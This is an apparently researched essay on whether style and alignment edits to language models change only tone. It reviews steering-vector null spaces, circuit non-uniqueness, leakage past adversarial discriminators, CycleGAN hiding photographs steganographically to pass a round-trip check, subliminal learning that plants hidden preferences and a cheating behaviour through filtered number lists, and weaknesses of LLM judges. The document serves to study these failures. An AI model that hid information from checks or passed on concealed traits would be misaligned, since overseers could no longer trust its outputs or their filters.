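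Suppose a toy model has three activations and two outputs, and its Jacobian on one prompt has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) are nearly 79 degrees apart, but both change the outputs by (1, 0), so the outputs on this prompt can't distinguish them. On a second prompt, the rows are (1, 0, 0.2) and (0, 1, 0). The vector (1, 0, 0) still changes the outputs by (1, 0), but (1, 0, 5) changes them by (2, 0), because 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2. The output changes on both prompts together identify the vector uniquely, because the zero vector is the only one that both Jacobians send to zero.

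The argument depends on the null spaces of *all* prompts sharing some direction. In an appendix headed "Why More Data Doesn't Help", Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that more prompts don't help if they all share a null space, but they don't measure whether real prompts do. They expect a large null space mainly because outputs lie close to a low-dimensional surface, so that many directions have very little effect. But a direction with any effect, however small, is outside the null space. A model with 50,000 tokens and 4,000 activations has far more outputs than inputs, so these sizes don't force its Jacobian to have a null space.

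The Jacobian approximation can also miss an effect. If an output depends on the square of the third activation, and that activation starts at zero, the Jacobian for that activation is zero, but a step of 5 changes the output by 25. Venkatesh and Kurapath give a second argument, based on cancelling matrices of the same kind, that doesn't depend on changes being small. As they note, it requires altering the weights, so it doesn't provide an alternative vector for a fixed model.

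### Does the experiment support the theorem?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested two open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, on formality, politeness and humour. For each trait, they computed a steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as requests for a formal and a casual message about the same topic. They then made a second version of the vector by adding a random vector perpendicular to it, and generated ten answers to each of 100 new prompts with each version. A program scored the answers for the trait from 0 to 1, using marker words, sentence length and other features of style.

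They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated them as equivalent when d was below 0.2. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d ranged from 0.07 to 0.12. They take this to confirm that the vectors are interchangeable, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

The added vectors may have been too short to matter. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that the random vector had length 1 and that they scaled it so that the sum was about as long as the original vector. Adding a perpendicular vector always increases the length, so the sum can be about as long as the original only if the added vector is relatively short. They don't report how long the steering vectors were. If one had length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would give a length of 10.05 and turn it by less than six degrees. Two vectors that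 close should produce similar answers whether or not the model has a null space.

It's also unclear whether the steering vectors had much effect. When Venkatesh and Kurapath used the random vector alone, it had 96% to 102% of the original vector's effect, which they read as near-perfect equivalence. But if a random vector makes text as formal as the formality vector does, the most likely explanation is that neither changed the score much. Comparing both with the unsteered model would test this. They did run formality at strength zero, but the result they report is the gap between the two curves, which stayed within about 0.02, less than a 2.5% deviation. If that percentage is relative to the score, the scores were around 0.9 out of 1, which leaves little room for steering to raise them.

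Their other criterion was that equivalent vectors should give highly correlated scores across prompts, but the correlations for ten random vectors ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. Random sampling accounts for some of the shortfall, since even the same vector produces different answers each time. Comparing two batches of answers from the same vector would have shown how much.

The averages probably also include some values above the 0.2 cut-off. For humour on Llama, d was 0.119 ± 0.119 across ten random vectors. Ten numbers between 0 and 0.2 with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 0.10, so if the ± is a standard deviation and d is a magnitude, at least one vector exceeded the cut-off. The same reasoning applies to an earlier run with five random vectors, where d was 0.159 ± 0.109. Values above 0.2 would mean that the random vectors were not all interchangeable by the paper's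 own standard. They wouldn't refute the null-space argument, because there is no particular reason to expect a random perpendicular vector to lie in the null space.

Even a uniformly small d would not show equivalence. Showing that a difference is smaller than some margin requires an equivalence test, with the margin fixed beforehand. More importantly, d compares only average scores for one trait. If a random vector made half the answers more formal and the other half less formal, d could be zero. It could also be zero if the vector doubled every drug dose, because the scoring program doesn't look at doses. Venkatesh and Kurapath call the score a "conservative test" because vectors with different scores can't be equivalent. That is true, but it means the score can only show that vectors differ, and they use it to conclude that vectors are equivalent.

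The paper's appendix suggests that the random vectors did affect the outputs. It estimates that only 20 to 25% of a random vector's squared length lies in the null space, and compares the rest to turbulence, which may have as much energy as a steady wind but no consistent direction. On this account, the other 75 to 80% reaches the outputs but doesn't push the style in any consistent direction.

If the appendix is right, the experiment illustrates that a vector can change a model's outputs while barely changing a style score. This is more relevant to alignment edits than a null space, which the experiment doesn't demonstrate.

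Venkatesh and Kurapath also list assumptions that would make a steering vector identifiable, including sparsity, statistical independence, consistency across layers and data from several environments. Adding the second prompt in the toy example was similar to using data from several environments. They leave testing these assumptions on real models to future work.

### Many explanations for one network

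Researchers can reasonably look for the mechanism directly instead of inferring it from outputs. Mechanistic interpretability tries to do this by describing what a network computes as a simpler algorithm located in particular parts of the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether only one such description of a network can meet the field's own criteria.

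One experiment used a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in more than one way. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

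Méloux and colleagues removed neurons and connections from a network in every possible combination and found 85 remaining circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. On average, they found 535.8 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, or about 45,500 readings in total. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and checked whether changing a step of the algorithm had the same effect as changing the matching neurons. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

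The median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

Méloux and colleagues could work out what the network computed, since they had every weight and could calculate every activation. But the criteria do not determine which simplified account of that computation is right. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter if an explanation is needed only to predict and control behaviour. It does matter for certifying that an edit left the model's knowledge alone, because the accounts differ on which components carry out the computation, and therefore on which ones the edit had to leave untouched.

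Toy networks may be a poor guide to language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three pretrained models with between one and two billion parameters. The models answered questions that need an intermediate step, such as one about *The Lion King* where the intermediate answer is "Simba" and the final answer is "Scar". Yavuz selected 12 neurons per question and overwrote their values with those from a simpler question whose answer is "Simba". In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to cause this change. This happened more often when the model was unsure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for "unsure" after seeing some of the results.

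In another experiment, he found 12 neurons in a smaller model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But when he replaced their values with those from questions about other capitals, nothing changed. The neurons had almost the same activations whatever the question, so there was no sign that they held information about any particular city. A researcher who ran only the usual control, zeroing random neurons, might have labelled them "capital neurons".

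*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) builds on Méloux and colleagues' finding by testing how much circuit explanations depend on the analyst. It varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and reports that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. This makes it harder to dismiss them as different descriptions of the same mechanism.

### What a label such as "formality" leaves open

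Simple counting gives a reason not to read too much into an edit's label, even if the full set of logits has no null space. Suppose a developer checks a steering vector with 4,096 entries using 100 test scores, and each score responds smoothly to small changes in the vector. The Jacobian has only 100 rows, so at least 3,996 independent directions leave every score unchanged, to a first approximation. For an edit that retrains about 65,000 numbers, the figure is over 64,900. More tests reduce the count, but few developers run tens of thousands of independent ones. Most of those directions may be harmless, but the developer can't tell which from the test scores.

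In the toy example, suppose the two outputs are the logits of "hence" and "definite". On a request for a cover letter, both (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) raise "hence" by 1 and leave "definite" unchanged, so either could pass as a formality vector. Now suppose that on a question about an X-ray, the Jacobian has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0.2). The vector (1, 0, 0) still affects only "hence", but (1, 0, 5) also raises "definite" by 1, which multiplies the odds of that word by about 2.7 relative to any word whose logit does not change.

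A developer could produce the second vector by accident. A steering vector computed from contrasting prompts contains whatever distinguishes the two sets on average. In a hypothetical example from Venkatesh and Kurapath, formal academic prompts might add technical jargon to the vector, business prompts a professional tone, and legal prompts more precise language. A developer could call any of these vectors "formality" and find that it makes emails more formal. But in an answer about pneumonia, the vector that makes language more precise could replace "a shadow that may be an infection" with the name of a disease.

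## What style-transfer systems leak

A vector that makes a diagnosis firmer along with the prose may only be a careless edit, and a careful one might change the prose alone. Researchers in text style transfer have tried to build systems that rewrite a text in another style while keeping its content. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2022) defines the task as learning p(t′ | s, t), the probability of a new text t′ given the original t and a desired style s. In the paper's example, the formal sentence "Please, let us know of your needs" becomes "What do you want?" A customer might feel that the rewrite also removed an offer of help.

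Style transfer would be easiest to learn from pairs of sentences that say the same thing in two styles, but few such pairs exist, so many groups used separate collections, such as positive and negative reviews. In their systems, an encoder turns each sentence into a vector, training removes the style from that vector, and a decoder writes a new sentence from what remains plus a label for the desired style. Much of this work counts sentiment as style, although most readers would call a reviewer's verdict content. The results are still relevant to alignment edits because they show how well training can remove one specified property from a representation.

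### Training against a discriminator

The usual method is adversarial training. Alongside the encoder h, it trains a discriminator D, a classifier that guesses the style z from the vector h(x). The two have opposite objectives:

- The discriminator minimises L(D(h(x)), z).
- The encoder minimises L_task − λ · L(D(h(x)), z).

L is a loss that grows as the discriminator's guesses get worse. L_task keeps the vector useful for its main job, and λ sets how strongly training rewards the encoder for the discriminator's mistakes. If both styles are equally common and the discriminator's accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance, the style appears to be gone from the vector.

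Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked this by freezing the encoder and training a new classifier on its vectors. In one experiment, the encoder was trained to predict the sentiment of tweets, and the attribute to remove was the author's race. A program had inferred the race labels from location and wording, so they follow dialect closely and are nearly labels of style. Without adversarial training, a classifier recovered the attribute from the vectors with 64.5% accuracy. With adversarial training, the discriminator scored 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, but a new classifier with the same architecture, using the same tweets, reached 56.0%. Across four combinations of task and attribute, the discriminators stayed near 50%, while the new classifiers scored between 56.0% and 63.1%.

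Fresh classifiers also recovered the attribute within the encoder's own training data, so overfitting doesn't explain the gap. Larger discriminators, heavier weights and several discriminators at once helped in some settings. Five discriminators lowered the 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task.

Six points above chance is an average, and the classifiers did better on a minority of tweets. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment with ten random starting points. At least nine of the ten fresh classifiers agreed on 946 of about 10,000 tweets, and they were right about 776 of those, or 82%.

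The leak was far larger in a style-transfer system that Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, tested the same year. They raised λ step by step and compared the discriminator's accuracy at guessing sentiment with that of a fresh classifier of identical design:

| Weight λ | Discriminator, during training | Fresh classifier, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
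| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |

At λ = 0.1, the discriminator had lost most of its accuracy, even though the vectors had lost none of the information it was trained to detect. This is probably because the encoder only has to beat the current discriminator. When the discriminator comes to rely on some feature of the vectors, training moves the information elsewhere, and the discriminator has to be retrained to detect it. A fresh classifier can learn to find the information because the vectors no longer change. The leak may be larger here than for the tweets because this encoder must keep enough information to rebuild a whole sentence, while the tweet encoder only needed enough for a yes-or-no classification.

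Subramanian and colleagues then dropped the adversarial term, and their system wrote better sentences. The decoder overwrote the old sentiment with the new one. Good restyling is therefore not evidence that a system separates style from content internally.

### A reported clean split

John, Bahuleyan and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, reported a much better result. They divided each sentence's vector into 8 numbers for style and 128 for content. Besides training against a discriminator, they trained the style numbers to predict sentiment and the content numbers to predict the sentence's words, excluding sentiment words and common function words. Classifiers trained afterwards on the style numbers predicted the sentiment of Yelp reviews with 97.4% accuracy. Classifiers trained on the content numbers reached 66% to 70%, compared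 with 60.2% for always guessing the more common label. They concluded that the style part contains style information, "whereas the content space does not".

Their figures for Amazon reviews don't support this. Guessing the style is 51.2% accurate there, while predicting it from the content numbers was 67.5% or 69.3% accurate, depending on the type of encoder. Predicting it from the style numbers was only 82.1% or 81.0% accurate, respectively. The supposedly style-free content numbers therefore kept more than half of the style numbers' advantage over guessing.

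The discriminator was also weak. It was a single softmax layer, which can only turn a weighted sum of the content numbers into a probability. Suppose two of those numbers are always +1 or −1, and a review is positive when they have the same sign. Each number is +1 equally often in positive and negative reviews, so the best-fitting softmax layer gives every review a 50% chance of being positive. John and colleagues rewarded their encoder for making the discriminator's output as even as possible, so this arrangement would earn a perfect score, even though multiplying the two numbers always gives the sentiment. There is no evidence that their encoder did this, but their training could not have prevented it. Similar gaps occur in practice. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports that, in an exploratory test on chest X-rays, nonlinear probes found demographic information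 that linear ones missed.

Some of the recovery on Amazon may be legitimate. If customers mostly complain about chargers and mostly praise novels, a classifier would predict sentiment better than chance even from a perfectly clean content vector, as in von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulations. The right target is then above chance, by an amount that depends on how strongly topic and sentiment are correlated, which John and colleagues didn't estimate. The discriminators in the other two studies still understated the information in the vectors, whatever its source, because fresh classifiers recovered more of it from the same vectors.

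*BLIND* (2022), a study of bias removal without demographic labels, found adversarial training too unstable to use and credited later methods, from 2020 and 2022, with handling leakage more effectively.

### Why matching distributions is not enough

Some models push the style code towards a standard distribution instead of using a discriminator. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do, August 2026) audits image models of this kind. Such a model gives each image a content code z_c, which might record the digit shown, and a style code z_s, which might record the slant of the strokes. Training makes the overall distribution of z_s resemble a standard normal distribution, and developers often take a good match as a sign that z_s contains no information about the digit.

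A single number is enough to show why this doesn't follow. Draw z_s from a standard normal distribution, and call the case "pneumonia" if it is positive and "bronchitis" if it is negative. The overall distribution of z_s is exactly right, so every measure of mismatch is zero, but the sign gives away the diagnosis with certainty. Independence requires z_s to have the same distribution *within* each diagnosis. Here one diagnosis has the right half of the bell curve and the other has the left. Bach and colleagues prove the general version for any number of equally common classes. (Shrestha and Fu's theorem avoids the problem, because it matches the distribution of content in each domain separately.)

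In five models of handwritten digits, the overall distributions matched closely, but a linear probe still recovered the digit from the style code with 74% to 100% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. In three of these models, the leak was not visible in the kind of two-dimensional plot that John and colleagues had offered as evidence that their model cleanly separated style from content.

A probe can't show whether the decoder uses the leaked information, so Bach and colleagues combined the content code of one image with the style code of an image of a different digit. In the model they studied most closely, an independent classifier assigned 96.5% of the results to the digit in the image that supplied the style code. Replacing only the style code therefore nearly always changed the digit. Yet the model had passed the usual checks. It reproduced images almost perfectly, and its content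 code sorted them by digit with 99.15% accuracy. Mixed codes are unlike anything in training, which could account for some of the failure. But when Bach and colleagues gradually moved the style code towards another digit's, the output switched digits after only about 38% of the move.

Even a style code that contained nothing about the digit would not make the two codes freely combinable. Bach and colleagues show that the mismatch between the codes seen in training and codes combined at random is the sum of four terms, none of them negative:

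- the dependence between content and style among images of the same digit, I(z_c; z_s | y)
- the mismatch between the content codes for each digit and the distribution assumed for them
- the leak itself, I(z_s; y)
- the mismatch in the overall distribution of style

Here I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and y is the digit. Matching the overall distribution removes only the last term. In single runs, gradient reversal, a form of adversarial training, cut the probe's accuracy from 100% to 21% but didn't reduce the estimated dependence within each digit. Another remedy cut that estimate by more than half but left the probe's accuracy at 40%.

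### A photograph inside a map

A more obvious safeguard is to check that someone can reconstruct the original from the restyled version. CycleGAN, which translates between two kinds of image, is trained with this check. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. Network F turns a photograph into a map, and network G turns a map into a photograph. Training requires the outputs to look like real maps and photographs. It also requires a round trip to return the original, so that G(F(x)) ≈ x for a photograph x. If the photograph can be recovered from the map, the map presumably kept the photograph's content.

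G recovered the photographs, including details that the maps didn't visibly show. One white roof had a pattern of black dots that reappeared in the right places, although the map showed plain grey there. F had stored the dots in faint, fine-grained variations of colour. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 ruined the reconstruction, and so did saving the map as a JPEG. Chu and colleagues could also make G produce a photograph of their choice by adding a faint signal to almost any map.

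This happened because a map contains less information than a photograph. The same map fits photographs with many different roof colours and tree positions, so an ordinary map could not pass the check, and training favoured maps that hid a copy of the missing details. Training F and G together made this easier, because G became more sensitive to the faint signal as F came to produce it.

A developer could create the same situation with text by training a model to write warm medical answers from which a second model can recover the plain ones. The second model might learn to decode "I'm so sorry" as "possible pneumonia" and "I'm sorry" as "definite pneumonia". It would then recover the plain answers perfectly, but the patient would never see that a diagnosis was uncertain. This example is hypothetical, but CycleGAN passed the same kind of check in much the same way.

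### A preference for cats in lists of numbers

Text can also carry hidden information when nobody has trained a model to put it there. Cloud and colleagues described the best-known case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. The procedure, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set it out, has four steps:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, saying that it loves cats.
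2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything else.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student", usually a copy of the same original model without the prompt, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In one experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a student model trained on only 25,800 lists of numbers answered "cat" 87% of the time.

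Skills and behaviors can pass this way too, not just preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and then fine-tuned students on its answers to unrelated instructions. The students' accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when only certain layers of both models were trained. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. A second teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on its number lists, the student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. A third teacher cheated at a chess task, and its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

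Developers often use language models to write training examples. Someone who read every example in these datasets would have found nothing about cats, French or cheating, so finding only warmth in the examples for a warmth edit doesn't show that they teach only warmth.

A student model sometimes picks up a topic from its teacher, apparently without the teacher's attitude to it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) also told one teacher in its prompt that it hated cats. Its students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which the loving teacher's students named as their favourite in 65% of answers and the hating teacher's students in 3%.

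The effect is strongest when teacher and student come from the same original model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, according to Dubiński and colleagues. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models need the same starting weights so that the same patterns of numbers correspond to the same traits in both. Shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. However, Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models.

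### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains two thin matrices instead of all a model's parameters. With 10,000 lists per dataset, the effect grew and then shrank as they raised the rank of the matrices. The preference for cats peaked at rank 8, and the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves peaked at rank 64. Fine-tuning all the parameters produced no effect. If they were right, a developer could avoid the problem by not using LoRA.

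Feng and colleagues disputed this in November. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. Feng and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall, then tuned the learning rate for each rank separately. The rise disappeared, and the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks. Full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly once they supplied 500,000 lists. Repeating a small dataset many times didn't have the same effect. They chose the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer, which makes every result look stronger, but they did this for all ranks. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, had already obtained the effect with full fine-tuning by giving the teacher a steering vector instead of a prompt.

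LoRA makes the effect much easier to produce, but it isn't the cause. With 25,800 lists, the rank-1 student answered "cat" 87% of the time, while the fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting an edit favours simple changes, and that a general preference for cats is simpler than memorising thousands of lists. A developer who chooses a small, low-rank edit to be cautious may get more of this side effect.

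In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific mechanism. They found that the prompt about cats shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in much the same direction. When they cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the effect on students almost vanished. Cancelling it in students after training removed more than half of the effect. The same vector changes both what a model says about cats and which numbers it writes. Its effect on the numbers is specific to each model, which would explain why unrelated students learn so little. The account fits simple preferences better than skills. The best steering vector that Dubiński and colleagues could find for letter counting reached 48.8%, well short of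 the best students.

### How much a failed search proves

A classifier that recovers a style puts a lower bound on the leak. When two styles are equally common, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of vectors. TV is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Any classifier with accuracy a therefore implies that TV is at least 2a − 1. Elazar and Goldberg's fresh classifier, at 56%, implies a TV of at least 0.12, apart from sampling error. A discriminator at 50% gives a lower bound of 0, which holds for any two distributions. In the example with the two signs, the softmax layer can't separate the styles even though TV is 1.

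A test's conditions limit what it can detect as much as its classifier does. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. Under that prompt, 98% of the student's answers to questions about its favourite animal contained "wolf". The figure was 13% with no system prompt and 1% with the model's default prompt. An auditor who used only the default prompt would have missed the preference.

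Searches of the training data have the same weakness. Feng and colleagues describe a variant of subliminal learning called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers ordinary questions while favouring, say, the United Kingdom. Students trained on these answers acquire the preference even after a language model, told which preference to look for, has removed every suspicious answer. Other researchers later found that the remaining answers contained faint traces of the preference, which people and language models could often spot. Ranking the training data by its influence on the student is also unreliable. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that training on the least influential tokens sometimes transmitted at least as much of the trait as training on a random selection.

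Using a check during training weakens it further, because training then favours whatever passes. Training directly targeted both the discriminators' 50% and CycleGAN's faithful round trips. Elazar and Goldberg recommend using a separately trained classifier, preferably with new data. Suppose a developer making an alignment edit penalises every warm answer that a fact-checking model finds inconsistent with the plain one. If the fact-checker then flags almost nothing, the facts may have survived, or the changes may have shifted to ones it misses, such as dropping the word "possible". Clinicians who had no part in the training could tell which happened, at least in the answers they read.

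## Measuring whether the answers changed

Clinicians have little time to read thousands of answers, so developers usually do most of the checking with software. The simplest programs compute a similarity score between an original text and its rewrite. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts short runs of words the two texts share. Newer scores, such as BERTScore, compare vectors that represent the words in context. Developers commonly take a high score as a sign that a rewrite kept the content.

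### Why good rewrites get low similarity scores

A similarity score takes no account of which differences the developer wanted. Suppose the original sentence is "The X-ray shows possible pneumonia in the right lung", and there are two rewrites:

- "The X-ray shows pneumonia in the right lung."
- "I'm so sorry, but going by your X-ray you may have pneumonia in your right lung."

The first version keeps eight of the original's nine words, and the second keeps five. A score based on shared words will be higher for the first version, although it drops the doubt about the diagnosis and the second changes only the tone.

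Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, measured how well scores such as BERTScore and BLEU agree with people's ratings of whether a rewrite kept the content. On existing collections of machine-written rewrites, the scores agreed fairly well with people, with an average correlation of 0.69 for BERTScore and 0.57 for BLEU. They suspected this was because the successful rewrites in those collections happened to stay close to the original wording, so they built a set of 500 rewrites where that was not the case. For each original sentence, one rewrite changed the style a lot and was meant to keep the content, while another changed the style less but contained a planted error. On this set, BERTScore's correlation fell to 0.11 and BLEU's to −0.17. For the rewrites that made headlines more positive or negative, BLEU's correlation was −0.82,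 meaning that the rewrites people rated most faithful tended to get the lowest BLEU scores.

This set shows that the scores can't tell a change of style from an error, but not how often they fail on ordinary rewrites, because it was built so that the wrong rewrites are closer to the original than the correct ones. A large Llama model did much better, with a correlation of 0.82, when the researchers told it the intended style change and asked it to rate the content. But many of the planted errors were easy to spot. In one, the president of China has lunch with Brazil's first lady instead of its president. In the version meant to keep the content, the two presidents "strengthen important ties over lunch", which the original headline didn't report.

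Results on real systems are less encouraging. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings for rewrites in English, Hindi and Bengali. BLEU's correlations with the ratings ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, and GPT-4's from 0.39 to 0.51. In two of the five tests, a simple comparison of sentence vectors correlated better with the ratings than GPT-4 did. Masking the sentiment words before computing BLEU should stop it from penalising the intended change, but this lowered its correlation in all three languages.

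### One changed word in a rewritten passage

A judge is a language model used to rate or approve texts. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) audited four judges in November, using 80 short passages with one subtle error planted in each. For example, "roughly 1.5 percent water" became "exactly 1.5 percent", and "some streams" became "all streams". Forty of the changes affected words such as "may", 29 affected frequency or quantity, and 11 affected precision.

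Each judge saw the original next to the altered passage under three conditions. In the first, nothing else in the passage was different. In the second, a language model had reworded everything except the altered sentence, which it copied exactly. The third used the same reworded passages, but the instructions included a checklist of things to compare, such as qualifications, frequency and scope. The judges had to decide whether each passage was acceptable as a "style-only" rewrite, and the right answer was always no. The table shows how often they approved one anyway:

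| Judge | Only the planted change | Rest of passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Among passages with a usable verdict in both conditions, rewording the surrounding text raised the false approval rate by 23.3 percentage points (GLM) to 60.0 points (DeepSeek). It never led a judge to reject a change it had approved in the unreworded passage. The checklist lowered the false approval rate by 24.0 to 76.0 points.

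The judges sometimes noticed the change and approved it anyway. DeepSeek rejected "We always mistake familiarity for understanding" as a replacement for "We often mistake" when nothing else had changed. It approved the same change when every sentence in the passage was reworded, even though it noted a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". Part of the problem is probably the standard the judges apply, since they may accept anything with the same gist when every sentence is different.

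The audit used a single rewriting model, Gemma, which was also the most lenient judge. In a check of 24 reworded passages, 20 may have contained some further change of meaning, so most of them probably deserved rejection for more than one reason. Missing verdicts left five of the eight comparisons less complete than planned, but no way of filling the gaps would reverse any of them. It is less clear how often the checklist rejects acceptable texts. The only acceptable texts in the audit were copies of the original with a heading added, and GLM with the checklist rejected 8 of 77 such copies. Kaliutau didn't test how many genuine paraphrases the checklist would reject.

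### Training data with "the same content in a new tone"

Developers often make training data for a style edit by asking a language model to rewrite existing answers in the new tone. Some then ask a judge to remove any rewrite that changed the meaning. Such changes are common. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from radiology reports. Depending on the model, 24% to 38% of the paraphrases were more or less certain than the original. For sentences reporting scientific findings, the range was 38% to 64%. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own output, the share of medical sentences with raised certainty grew from 20% after one round to 40% after five.

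These figures come from another judge, GPT-5.4 mini, answering a subjective question. People who compared the same pairs of sentences often disagreed about which sounded more certain, though the judge matched their average opinion better than a typical individual did. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but such disagreement alone wouldn't explain why certainty rose more often than it fell.

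Suppose a developer has Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase 1,000 medical sentences. At the rates that Belem and colleagues found, about 199 would come out more certain and 92 less certain. If a judge then approved 78% of these faulty paraphrases, as DeepSeek did without the checklist, about 155 overconfident sentences and 72 underconfident ones would reach the training set. This is only a rough guide, because the paraphrasing and approval rates come from different kinds of text. Because the overconfident sentences would outnumber the underconfident ones, training on this data would teach the model to be more certain.

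A developer who then found the edited model overconfident might blame the new tone, when the model had learned from overconfident sentences. Similarly, the accuracy that models lose after warmth training may come from the content of the training data rather than the warmer tone. Even if a developer asked for the same content in a new tone, the data may not match that instruction.

Better instructions help somewhat. Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. This reduced the share of paraphrased scientific findings with altered certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%, and increases in certainty became about as common as decreases. That balance may matter more for training data than the overall rate, because the changes no longer consistently go in one direction. Developers can also test their own filter as Kaliutau did, by planting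 known errors and counting how many it misses.

### An edit designed to leave the answers alone

Comparing one text with another is also limited because models sample their answers. If an edited model names a different film director from the original, the difference may be due only to sampling. The comparison should therefore be between the two models' distributions of answers.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, designed an edit with this in mind. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, teaches a model to add hedges that match its own uncertainty while leaving its distribution of answers unchanged. It has five steps:

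1. Draw an answer from the original model.
2. Split it into separate claims. (The researchers skipped this in practice, because at least 98% of their short answers contained only one.)
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim, as the share of its other answers to the same question that don't contradict it.
4. Add a hedge that matches the confidence. For example, "possible" covers values from 0.4 to 0.55, and "likely" covers 0.55 to 0.7.
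5. Join the hedged claims into a new answer.

They drew ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions and fine-tuned the original model on the hedged versions. In one version of the method, a second language model wrote the hedge into the sentence, and in the other, a template added a short sentence such as "It is likely" at the end.

Their example is the question "Who pushed Big Bird?" Suppose the original model answers Elmo five times out of ten, Grover three times and Oscar twice. Each Elmo answer matches four of the other nine, so its confidence is 4/9, or 0.44, and its hedge is "possible". Each Grover answer has a confidence of 2/9, or 0.22, and the hedge "unlikely". Each Oscar answer has a confidence of 1/9, or 0.11, and the hedge "almost impossible". The training data then contain all ten answers with their hedges added, so the counts without the hedges are still five, three and two.

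The general argument uses the idea of a pushforward, which is the distribution you get by drawing from one distribution and applying a fixed rule to each result. Let Y be an answer drawn from the original model, let f be the rule that adds the hedge, and let n be a function that reduces an answer to the name it contains. Adding a hedge never changes the name, so n(f(y)) = n(y) for every answer y. It follows that, for every name a,

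P(n(f(Y)) = a) = P(n(Y) = a)

It is like writing a comment on every ticket in a raffle, which doesn't affect anyone's chance of winning.

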